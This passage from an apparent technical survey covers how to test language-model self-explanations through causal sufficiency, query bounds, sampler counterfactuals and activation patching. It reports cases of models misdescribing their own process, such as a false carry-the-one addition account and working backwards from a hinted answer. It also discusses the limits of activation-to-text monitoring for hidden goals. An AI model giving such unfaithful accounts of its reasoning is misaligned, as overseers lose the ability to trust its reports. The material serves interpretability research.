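The choice between rival definitions also matters less here than it did for bank loans. Weak, strong and direct sufficiency differed in the loan example because income affects savings. Beckers similarly distinguishes three kinds of counterfactual by what happens to the other factors when one changes. The others may all stay fixed, all follow their equations, or some may stay fixed as a witness, as in Halpern's definition. For example, the bank refuses an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. If the savings stay fixed, the applicant would need an income above 100,000 for the bank to approve the loan. If the savings rise with income, anything above 85,000 is enough.

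Beckers proves that these distinctions disappear when no input affects another, a condition he calls Independence. Weak, strong and direct sufficiency become equivalent, as do the three kinds of counterfactual dependence. An input that one holds fixed, such as an independent pixel, would have kept its value anyway. Under Independence, every part of a minimal sufficient explanation is also an actual cause by his definition.

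Beckers uses the theorems to warn that methods that assume Independence lose distinctions that loan applicants need. The assumption is reasonable for testing a self-explanation against the prompt, but it fails once the causal model includes something between the prompt and the answer, such as written reasoning or the variables F and G from the three circuits.

### Flip sets and sufficient sets

Necessity and sufficiency are also closely related in this setting, although they are tested separately. A flip set is a set of factors that can all be changed together to change the answer while everything else stays the same. A sufficient set is a set of factors whose current values guarantee the answer whatever values the other factors take. Either kind of set is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2021), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations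 and Back Again*, prove that a full list of the minimal sets of either kind determines the full list of the other. Each minimal sufficient set is a minimal hitting set of the minimal flip sets, which means that it contains at least one factor from every minimal flip set and would no longer do so if any factor were removed. The same is true with the roles reversed.

The constructed example is small enough to check by hand. In each case below, the hint and the content are both present and the model answers B.

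| Model | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flip sets |
|---|---|---|
| Y = H or K | {H} and {K} | {H, K} |
| Y = H and K | {H, K} | {H} and {K} |

The first row has one flip set, {H, K}. A set hits it by containing either H or K, which gives the two sufficient sets, {H} and {K}. To hit both of these, a set must contain both factors, which gives back the flip set.

The proof is short. If a set of factors shares no factor with some flip set, an experimenter can hold that set fixed and still flip the answer, so it isn't sufficient. Conversely, if a set isn't sufficient, some change to the factors outside it flips the answer, so those outside factors contain a flip set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the result to earlier work by Reiter and adds that a factor belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flip set. This explains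 why Halpern's verdict on Y = H or K (the pair is the cause) and Beckers's (each is a cause) involve the same two factors.

The duality holds only if both tests use the same range of alternatives. The hint-first model still answers B when an experimenter deletes the hint, so the figures look sufficient. It answers C when the experimenter replaces the hint with a hint at C, so the hint alone is a flip set. The theorem still holds even though {K} doesn't hit {H}, because the figures were sufficient only over a range that left out hints at C. A study that deletes text in one test and replaces it in the other can therefore report necessity and sufficiency scores for different ranges of alternatives.

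### The number of queries

A claim can be identifiable from queries but require too many of them to check in practice. A single query confirms or refutes a claim that a named edit would flip the answer. A single counterexample refutes a claim of strict sufficiency, which says that the stated reasons always give the answer. But confirming strict sufficiency can take 2ᵈ queries if the prompt has d other factors that can each be present or absent, because the model might answer B for every combination except one. That is about a million queries for 20 factors and over a billion for 30.

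Claims that an edit is the smallest have a similar problem, because they imply that every smaller edit fails. With 100 possible changes to a prompt, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to test.

Rates are much cheaper to estimate. If an experimenter draws n prompts at random from the reference distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed rate is off by ε or more:

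P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To get within 0.05 of the true rate with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 738

The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the number of factors in the prompt. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of queries, to about 2,950. In earlier experiments, Pawar and colleagues used three trials for each factor's score, so the formula guarantees only that the error is below about 0.78. Their averages over many cases are far more reliable than any single factor's score.

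If all 738 prompts get the answer B, the experimenter can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.4% of the distribution. That is strong evidence for a rule that only has to hold for 95% of the distribution. But it provides little evidence about whether a rare sentence such as "ignore all hints" would break the rule, unless such sentences appear often enough in the distribution.

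### Searching for an explanation

Checking a given explanation is easier than finding a good one. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds small sets of features that are sufficient up to a chosen error rate. It works for any classifier with binary features, and the number of queries grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of features.

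The algorithm relies on a decision tree that approximates the classifier. The full tree may be far too large to build, so the algorithm follows only the branch that the given input takes. At each step, it adds the feature that does most to keep the output stable when other features change at random. It then checks on random samples that the chosen features are sufficient, within the permitted error. By contrast, the three researchers say it is easy to construct classifiers for which two features usually determine the prediction but the greedy search in Anchors returns a large fraction of all the features.

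The guarantee covers most inputs but not all, and the alternatives are uniformly random combinations of features. For a prompt, that would mean including or deleting each phrase with equal probability, which produces strange text. But requiring no exceptions can make an explanation useless, because the only set of features that is always sufficient may be the full set, even when a single feature is sufficient in 99% of cases.

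*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) measures how much the model's structure matters when the criterion is strict sufficiency. It considers models with n features in which every answer has a sufficient set of at most k features.

| Model and access | Queries or examples that are enough | Queries or examples that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, free choice of inputs | About 2ᵏ × k log n | About 2ᵏ + k log n |
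| Monotone model, free choice of inputs | n, or about k⁸ log n | About k log n |
| Monotone model, random examples only | | About 2ᵏ + k log n |

A model is monotone if switching a feature on never turns a positive answer into a negative one. For such a model, one query can replace 2ᵈ. To find out whether some features guarantee a positive answer, the experimenter keeps them on and switches everything else off. This is the worst case, so if the answer stays positive, it stays positive for every other combination. Angluin's algorithm starts from all the features that are on and tries to drop them one at a time, which takes at most n queries. The newer method's query count grows more slowly with n but includes a large factor of k⁸. Ignoring constants, with k = 3 it needs fewer queries than Angluin's algorithm only when there are roughly 100,000 features or more.

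In the last row of the table, the auditor has a log of random prompts and answers but can't choose the prompts. Even for a monotone model, the auditor then needs a number of examples exponential in k, so being able to choose the prompts is valuable in itself.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) give a matching result for necessity in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*. Their algorithm searches a monotone model for the smallest edit that flips an answer. Trying all single changes, then all pairs and so on takes a number of queries that grows like dᵐ, where d is the number of features and m is the size of the smallest successful edit. Their algorithm replaces d with a power of the model's sensitivity, the largest number of features that could each flip the answer alone on any one input, and multiplies the result by log d. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in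 the worst case.

The function Y = H or K is monotone, but a language model usually isn't. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, and an instruction to ignore hints can cancel the effect of a hint. An experimenter might still assume monotonicity for a few chosen factors, such as that adding evidence for B never makes the model abandon B. Unless they test every combination of those factors, any strict conclusion depends on that assumption.

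### Sampled answers

Suppose the model samples its answers and, for one question, answers B 60% of the time with the hint and 40% without it. On one occasion, the prompt contained the hint and the model answered B. Was the hint necessary for that answer?

The answer depends on Pearl's PNS, which compares the two prompts on the same random draw:

PNS = P(Yₓ = 1 and Yₓ′ = 0)

Here x means the hint is present and x′ means it is absent. Each possible draw is one of four types, depending on the answer it leads to under each prompt. The table shows three ways to distribute the draws among these types.

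| With the hint | Without the hint | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 | Mechanism 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| B | Another answer | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Another answer | B | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Another answer | Another answer | 40% | 24% | 0% |

All three mechanisms answer B 60% of the time with the hint (the sum of the first two rows) and 40% of the time without it (the sum of the first and third rows). But they differ in PNS, which is the second row. PN is the second row divided by 0.6, the share of draws that give B with the hint, so it is 1/3, 0.6 or 1 depending on the mechanism.

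Tian and Pearl prove that such quantities must lie within certain bounds. Their result requires exogeneity, which here means that the choice of prompt is unrelated to how the model would respond on that draw. This holds when an experimenter picks the prompt without knowing the sampler's random numbers. Write p for the probability of B with the hint and q for its probability without the hint. Then

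max(0, p − q) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

Dividing all three parts of the PNS inequality by p gives the bounds for PN, and dividing them by 1 − q gives those for PS. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, PNS lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and both PN and PS lie between 1/3 and 1. Mechanisms 1 and 3 reach the two ends of these ranges. The bounds are sharp, so no further analysis of the same data can tighten them.

The range shrinks to a point if the model is monotonic in the hint, meaning that adding the hint never turns an answer of B into something else on any draw. The third row of the table is then empty, and

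PNS = p − q, PN = (p − q) / p, PS = (p − q) / (1 − q)

In the example these are 0.2, 1/3 and 1/3. Epidemiologists call the corresponding assumption "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone. Queries can refute the assumption by showing that the hint lowers the rate of B, but they can't confirm it, because Mechanisms 2 and 3 violate it and give the same rates as Mechanism 1.

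Monotonicity is more plausible for a model that answers immediately than for one that reasons first, because a hint may change an early word in the reasoning and cause a run that would have answered B to give a different answer.

### More data of the same kind

More queries make the estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 more precise but don't narrow the range, because each query is a new draw and nobody ever sees the same draw under both prompts. Token probabilities don't narrow it either, because all three mechanisms have the same two rates. If the answer is a single token, its probabilities give those rates exactly, so the auditor doesn't need many hundreds of queries to estimate them. If the model reasons before it answers, the auditor still has to average over many reasoning texts.

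Medical researchers can sometimes narrow the range by adding records of people who chose their own treatment. Li and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* describes an invented vaccine trial in which 53% of vaccinated people and 48% of unvaccinated people escape the virus. The share of people who would escape the virus only if vaccinated could be anything from 5% to 52%. Adding data on 1,500 people who decided for themselves narrows this to between 33% and 41%. Only 32% of those who chose the vaccine escaped the virus, so their choice was related to how vulnerable they were, and the calculation uses this relationship. An auditor can't use a log of prompts to narrow the range for a single question in this way, because the sampler's random numbers are unrelated to which version a user sends.

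The width of the range depends on the rates. If the model answers B 98% of the time with the hint and 2% without it, PN is at least 0.98. In the auditor's log from earlier sections, the model answered B on every hinted prompt and on 70% of the others. The upper and lower bounds on PNS are then both 0.3, so the values of PN and PS given earlier follow from the rates alone.

If the model answers B half the time with or without the hint, the probability of necessity (PN) can be anything from 0 to 1. The hint might make no difference to any run, or it might reverse the answer in every run, with the changes cancelling out. An experimenter who finds no change in the rate of B therefore can't conclude that the hint was unnecessary on a particular run.

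Courts have often treated a defendant as responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk of the injury. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is a cautious version of the "more probable than not" standard, because PN is then above one half whether or not monotonicity holds. An auditor could apply the same rule to a hint. In the example, the hint multiplies the rate of B by 1.5, which guarantees only that PN is at least 1/3, so it remains unclear whether PN exceeds one half.

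The probability that an explanation is true is harder to identify from queries when the explanation covers several alternatives. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2022) extends the bounds to any number of treatments and outcomes. Its example is a cancer patient who wants to know how likely it is that surgery would kill him, chemotherapy would do nothing and radiation would cure him. In the experimental data, 71% of surgery patients died, chemotherapy was ineffective for 61%, and radiation cured 63%. Together, these figures are consistent with any probability from 0 to 61% that all three are true of him. A model's explanation that "with a hint at C I would have chosen C, and with no hint I would have chosen D" has the same form.

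### Assumptions about the random draws

Getting a single value requires a noise coupling. The usual choice is the Gumbel sampler, which adds a random number to each token's log probability and picks the token with the highest total.

Let D be the random number for B minus the random number for the other answer. With the hint, B's log probability is higher than the other answer's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405, so B is selected whenever D is above −0.405. Without the hint, B's log probability is lower by the same amount, so B is selected only if D is above 0.405.

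| Value of D | Share of draws | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.405 | 40% | B | B |
| Between −0.405 and 0.405 | 20% | B | Another answer |
| Below −0.405 | 40% | Another answer | Another answer |

This is Mechanism 1, so PN is 1/3. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proves that this sampler has a property called counterfactual stability. If a run produced one outcome, a change in the probabilities can switch it to another only if the change multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the original's. When there are only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, which is why PN equals the monotone value here.

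A flip test with fresh draws gives a different number. If the experimenter deletes the hint and samples again, the answer changes 60% of the time, which matches Mechanism 2. But the answer also changes 40% of the time if the experimenter leaves the hint in and samples again. Much of the flip rate therefore comes from redrawing, so a study that reports flip rates for a sampled model should also report how often the answer changes with the same prompt.

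With three possible answers, even ordinary samplers can give different values of PN. Suppose the probabilities of A, B and C are 20%, 60% and 20% with the hint and 50%, 40% and 10% without it. The Gumbel sampler gives a PN of about 0.35 for an answer of B. Another common sampler draws a number between 0 and 1, adds up the answers' probabilities in a fixed order, and picks the answer that takes the total past that number. PN is 0.5 if the order is A, B, C and 1/3 if B comes first. Changing the order changes the counterfactual without affecting the model's answer probabilities under any prompt.

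Chatzi and colleagues defend the Gumbel sampler by arguing that stability favours the original text where the probabilities allow it. They tested it on a story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses her crew's love. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh random numbers, the new story diverged after a few words. With the original random numbers, it followed the first story up to the end of the search for the treasure, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. They also report Haugh and Singal's criticism that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application and that it can permit counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

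Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that the coupling favours the original token even if its meaning has changed. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual replaces the bear with a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the random numbers makes option 2 more likely, so the model's caution with the bear counts as evidence that it would have been brave with the lion. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem if an edit reorders the options.

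Pona and colleagues instead apply the coupling to the meaning of the action. They classify the original action, for instance as cautious or courageous, work out which class the model would have chosen in the new situation, and then pick an action that fits. This requires only samples from the model, but somebody has to choose the classes. Pona and colleagues also prove that, averaged over the random draws, their counterfactuals reproduce the model's ordinary behaviour in the new situation. Therefore, no set of queries could show that their coupling is right and the token-level one is wrong.

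### Knowing the sampler and its seed

If the developer has stored the random numbers, the assumption can be replaced with a fact about the software. In the Gumbel example, the developer can look up D for that run. If D was 0.1, the hint was necessary for that answer, and the PN is 1 rather than 1/3. If D was 1.2, the hint was not necessary, and the PN is 0.

The initial seed alone may not be enough. When Chatzi and colleagues regenerate the end of a text, the beginning becomes part of the input, so a sampler that restarted from the same seed would use its first random numbers on the wrong tokens. They therefore save the state of the random number generator at every token. If nobody saved the seed or these states, Ravfogel and colleagues' method, which infers the random numbers from the text, gives only a distribution over D, and the answer is again 1/3.

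Even a perfect replay of a long output depends on a convention for matching random numbers to words. If deleting the hint makes the reasoning one word longer, every later random number applies to a different word than before. The replay still shows what this software would have produced, but the result may depend more on that accidental shift than on the hint. If the server's load affects the arithmetic, as it does at some commercial services, the stored random numbers may not reproduce even the original run.

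This raises the question of whether the sampling noise is part of the model. Chatzi and colleagues include the sampler in their causal model, which makes sense for explaining why a particular user received a particular answer. The deployed system consists of the network and the sampler, and with a different draw the user might have avoided a bad decision.

The network receives the tokens that the sampler picked but not the random numbers used to pick them, so its explanations can't draw on how close the sampler came to picking other tokens. It is therefore fairer to read "because of the hint" as a claim that the hint raised the probability of B, in this case from 40% to 60%. Queries can check that claim without a noise coupling. The explanation "without the hint I would have given a different answer this time" is a stronger claim, and queries alone can only show that its probability of being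 true is between 1/3 and 1.

### The route to the answer

Queries can fail to identify actual causes even when a model is deterministic. The three circuits all have the table Y = H or K, but the hint is an actual cause by itself in circuit 2 and no cause at all in circuit 3. No number of black-box queries on the four prompts can determine which circuit the model contains. Token probabilities don't distinguish the circuits either, since each gives its answer with probability 1.

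Testing more prompts can rule out some explanations, but it can't establish whether the model copied the hint on the original prompt, where the hint and the content both pointed to B. Suppose the auditor tries a prompt whose hint is B and whose content yields C, and the model answers B. This rules out the content-first model, but the hint-first model is not the only one left. A third model might always do the calculation and compare the result with any hint, following the hint if the two conflict or the calculation fails, and otherwise giving the calculated result. It would give the same answers as the hint-first model on every prompt, but its answer to the original prompt would come from the calculation.

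An auditor may reasonably find the hint-first model more likely because it is simpler. That is a judgment about how networks tend to work and doesn't follow from the answers, though evidence from inside other networks might support it.

The table lists what an auditor can establish with each kind of access. In every column, the auditor can send prompts and see the outputs, and also has the access named at the top. An auditor with internal access can also read token probabilities and edit the reasoning text, but may not have the stored random numbers.

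| Claim | Outputs only | Token probabilities | Sampler and seed | Editable reasoning text | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named edit flips a deterministic model's answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The stated reasons always give B over a finite range (deterministic model) | Yes, in up to 2ᵈ queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hint raises the probability of B from 40% to 60% | Estimate | Exact for one-token answers | Estimate | Estimate | Exact for one-token answers |
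| This sampled answer would have been different without the hint | Range | Range | Yes | Range | Range |
| About half of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning | No | No | No | Estimate | Estimate |
| The answer came from the hint and not from the calculation | No | No | No | Only if the written text carries one of the routes | Open to testing |

A user who can't see a model's raw reasoning is limited to the first column, or to the second if the service returns token probabilities. They can refute many self-explanations, including every false claim that a particular edit would change a deterministic model's answer. But if the prompt contained the hint and the model's explanation is that it worked out B for itself, the user can't find out whether that is true by sending more prompts.

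## What access to the model's internals adds

Someone with internal access can look at the activations to see whether the model took B from the hint or from the calculation. In circuit 2, the hint-first model, F is 1 and G is 0, while in circuit 3, F is 0 and G is 1. But a real network has no activations labelled F and G, and an activation can carry information about the hint without affecting the answer. Researchers therefore change activations as well as reading them.

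### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose two similar prompts that get different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
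3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved value and let everything downstream follow.
4. See how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat this for the other activations of interest.

To test an explanation that mentions a hint, the experimenter can run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one without the hint, then patch activations from one run into the other. Patching an altered activation into the original run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the original value is necessary for the answer. Patching an original activation into the altered run, or denoising, tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer.

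Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a component C switches on only if A and B are both on. Noising finds both A and B, because changing either one switches C off, but denoising finds neither, because restoring one leaves the other off. If C instead switches on when either A or B is on, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

Restoring a late activation also restores the effects of everything that fed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the head was also necessary. If restoring a late activation brings back an answer, that activation may simply hold the answer, however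 the network computed it.

The choice of prompts also matters, because patching only identifies components that respond to the difference between them. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds the components that respond to which person is named but misses any that detect a question about a country's leader. Similarly, if both prompts contain the figures, patching can miss a calculation that runs in both.

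### Freezing the backup

In the constructed example, the original prompt contains the hint and the figures, and the altered prompt contains neither, so F and G are both 0 in the altered run. The table shows the model's answer in six patching experiments.

| Experiment | Circuit 1 (both routes run) | Circuit 2 (hint first) | Circuit 3 (content first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, F set to 0 | B | B | B |
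| Original run, G set to 0 | B | B | B |
| Original run, F set to 0, G frozen at its actual value | B | Another answer | B |
| Original run, G set to 0, F frozen at its actual value | B | B | Another answer |
| Altered run, F copied from the original run | B | B | Another answer |
| Altered run, G copied from the original run | B | Another answer | B |

Changing F or G alone in the original run never changes the answer. In circuit 2, freezing G stops the calculation from taking over, so G is the witness in Halpern's definition of an actual cause.

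Path patching is a common way to do this. It lets a change reach only one chosen target and keeps the other components as they were in the original run, whereas ordinary patching lets the change affect everything downstream. Patching the connection from F to the answer therefore holds G at its original value.

Denoising also distinguishes these three circuits without freezing anything, because a route that did not run has no active value to copy. But this works only if one component is enough to restore the answer.

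Freezing too many components can hide a cause. If an experimenter deletes the hint from the prompt but freezes both F and G, circuit 2 still answers B, because the hint acts through F. So the experimenter needs some idea of which component is the backup.

### Redundancy in real networks

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it answers "Mary". Heads called name movers copy the name into the answer. If researchers disable them, backup heads that had contributed little take over. Other researchers found that when they disabled an entire layer of a language model, later layers partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect.

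Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, identifies cases of preemption and argues that researchers who test components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also argues that a component can play a causal role even if removing it would change nothing.

Compensation in real networks is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the main component's effect was still detectable. But the remaining effect can be misleadingly small. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched the name movers in GPT-2 small and found an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When they averaged over many choices of which downstream components to freeze, the order reversed, with the name movers scoring 1.16 and the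 backups 0.60.

In broader tests, however, freezing all the eligible downstream heads gave worse results for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, it helped identify task-specific heads but lowered the other two scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that patching several heads together can achieve some of the same benefit, because it may change a main head and its backup at the same time.

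Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since found evidence of it in GPT-2 small, which is small by current standards. They patched the connections between components using both noising and denoising, and classified a connection as part of an "OR gate" if only denoising found it. As a check, they removed these connections, and removing just one hardly changed the output. Nearly all the connections into any one gate came from components with the same function.

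Chen and colleagues describe these connections as backup paths, which suggests preemption. But denoising a backup that has not started restores nothing, as with G in circuit 2. Connections that pass the denoising test were therefore probably active already, which points to overdetermination. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the results combine many prompts and could look the same if one connection produced the output on some prompts and its backup produced it on others.

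Redundancy can also occur within a single feature (a pattern of activation that represents something recognisable). *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that disabling a single unit barely changed a model's predictions, because training had spread each feature over many units. To measure the feature's effect, an experimenter has to remove it from all those units at once.

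Some tasks have no obvious backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models represent whether something is animate. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced the study's measure of retained performance to below 0.1 in every model, while removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. A search also found no strong backup circuit.

Mueller also warns that the last event in a causal chain may not depend on the first, even when each event depends on the one before it. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A model's report of its process could similarly describe steps that each caused the next, even though the first made no difference to the answer.

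A test that measures only effects on the final output can miss real steps in the model's computation. Researchers had found a feature in a small model, Pythia 70M, that helps it continue numbered lists, but the feature seemed to have no inputs. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output and found earlier features that detected individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, and then increasing sequences.

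### Checking a reported process

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a real example of a false process report. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got this, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The researchers traced the computation with an attribution graph, which shows how much each internal feature contributed to others. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The network combined the two results to get 95.

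Correct answers can't refute the model's explanation, because both methods give 95.

The explanation is partly right, since the network did use the sum of 6 and 9. The carrying is false, though the evidence for this is less direct. The graph contains no carried 1, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The graph also comes from a replacement network that the researchers trained to imitate the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the graph explains the original network only if the replacement is faithful.

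Changing features in the original model is a more direct test. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The model gave the year as 1995, which is 36 more than 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes another method of addition that people would be unlikely to report using. A model's addition module computes several remainders of the sum in parallel, such as those from dividing it by 2, 5 and 10.

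Tests like these can also support a model's explanation. In another of Anthropic's examples, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain, a headache and high blood pressure. Claude recommended asking about visual disturbances, and explained that her symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features representing it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model was most likely to recommend asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of a different disorder. The diagnosis the model gave as its reason was therefore necessary for its original recommendation.

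The researchers also found a case similar to the hint in the constructed example. When they asked Claude for the cosine of a large number and hinted at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested answer. But when it had to find the square root of 0.64, its features showed that it had computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it wrote.

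### Scoring free-text explanations by patching

Tracing a computation takes a lot of work. Anthropic says it takes a person a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, propose a score that doesn't require anyone to work out the process:

1. Replace some words in the question so that the correct answer changes.
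2. Copy one activation at a time from the original run into the altered run, for each word and each layer of the network.
3. Record how much each copied activation raises the probability of the original answer. This gives a grid of effects, Cₐ.
4. Do the same for the words of the explanation, and average over them to get a second grid, Cₑ.
5. Compare the two grids.

The score, which they call causal faithfulness, is

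CaF = 1 − cosine distance(Cₑ, Cₐ)

It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 1 if the two grids have the same pattern, even if the effects in one are larger overall.

Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on three tasks, with 100 questions per task. Each cell in the table shows two scores, the first for the model without training to follow instructions and the second for the model with it.

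| Task | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 0.13, 0.25 | 0.18, 0.39 | 0.34, 0.37 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.08, 0.11 | 0.26, 0.41 | 0.34, 0.39 |
| Spotting an illogical statement | −0.06, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.40 | 0.39, 0.51 |

The instruction-trained models scored higher in all nine comparisons. But those models received no worked examples, while the others received three, so the prompts may explain part of the difference. A similar measure based on SHAP instead of patching gave the opposite result for the largest model on all three tasks.

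Yeo and colleagues argue that patching is more reliable than SHAP, which combines many unnatural versions of the input. They checked this by changing the words that made a statement illogical. Patching gave those words more weight than the others in nearly 95% of cases, both before and after the change. SHAP did so in only 12% of the changed cases.

Even so, the score shows only whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the network, not whether the explanation is true. In the constructed example, "I chose B because of the hint" and "I ignored the hint" could both depend on the activations that represent the hint. A true explanation could also get a low score if the network used different layers to write it than to choose the answer.

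### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe activations in English. One copy of the model receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short phrases about it. A second, shortened copy tries to reproduce the activation from those phrases. Training rewards both copies when the reproduced activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the reproduced activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

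Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass this test without explaining anything. Suppose the description is that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to reproduce the activation, so the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score, which only measures how well the description identifies the activation.

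They support this with Anthropic's own tests, in which researchers removed individual claims from the descriptions. Removing true claims worsened the reproduction more than removing false ones did, but false claims close to the subject of the text also helped more than unrelated ones. Training didn't reduce the rate of invented details. All the claims tested were about the input text, so the tests show even less about claims about what the model was doing.

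The argument applies to the reproduction score, but researchers can also test a description by intervening on the model's activations. According to one description of an activation, the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reproduced an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the activation affected the choice of rhyme.

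Šekrst and Geld accept such evidence. They want researchers to use it to test claims about what an activation does, and to label untested claims as hypotheses. They trust the tool least on hidden goals and on whether a model believes it is being tested, because researchers have no independent record of either. An intervention can show that some internal state affects the model's behaviour, but that state may not be the belief the description mentions. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

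*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether a model can report a state that researchers have planted in it. The researchers inject a concept into the activations at one of ten positions in a text and ask the model to report the position. To find out what the reports depend on, they examine how the injection changes the output of 32 attention heads, then subtract the strongest parts of that change. The results suggest that those parts help cause correct reports, although the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

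This is evidence that some reports depend on the internal states they describe. But locating an injected concept is much simpler than explaining an answer. The addition example shows that a model can compute a sum correctly and still misreport the method it used.

### More than one account of the same network

A report such as "I added the first two numbers and then the third" has only a few variables, but the network has many activations. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a simple account is true of a large network. Researchers match each variable in the account to some part of the network. The account is true under that matching if intervening on the variables has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts.

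The Stanford AI Lab post illustrates the test with its network that adds three numbers. According to the account being tested, the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. For inputs 1, 3 and 5, the intermediate sum would be 4, and for 4, 5 and 6 it would be 9. An experimenter copies the activation thought to hold this sum from the second run into the first. If the account is correct, the network should then output 9 + 5 = 14. A network can fail some of these tests even if it adds every set of numbers correctly.

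An account can pass these tests without being the only possible one. Suppose the network is circuit 1, in which F and G are both 1 in the original run. An analyst could define a new variable G′ that is 1 only when G is 1 and F is 0. The model answers B whenever F or G′ is 1, so the analyst could also describe the network as circuit 2.

To intervene on G′, the analyst sets G to the value chosen for G′. Every intervention on F and G′ then affects the answer exactly as circuit 2 predicts. For example, the actual value of G′ is 0, so the analyst holds it at 0 by setting G to 0. If the analyst also sets F to 0, the model no longer answers B. By the account with F and G′, the hint alone caused the answer, whereas by the account with F and G, the hint and the content caused it together.

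Likewise, in Halpern's forest fire example, adding a variable for a match without lightning makes the lightning the only cause. Networks often spread a single feature over many activations, so a rule that rejected G′ as artificial because it combines two activations would also reject genuine features.

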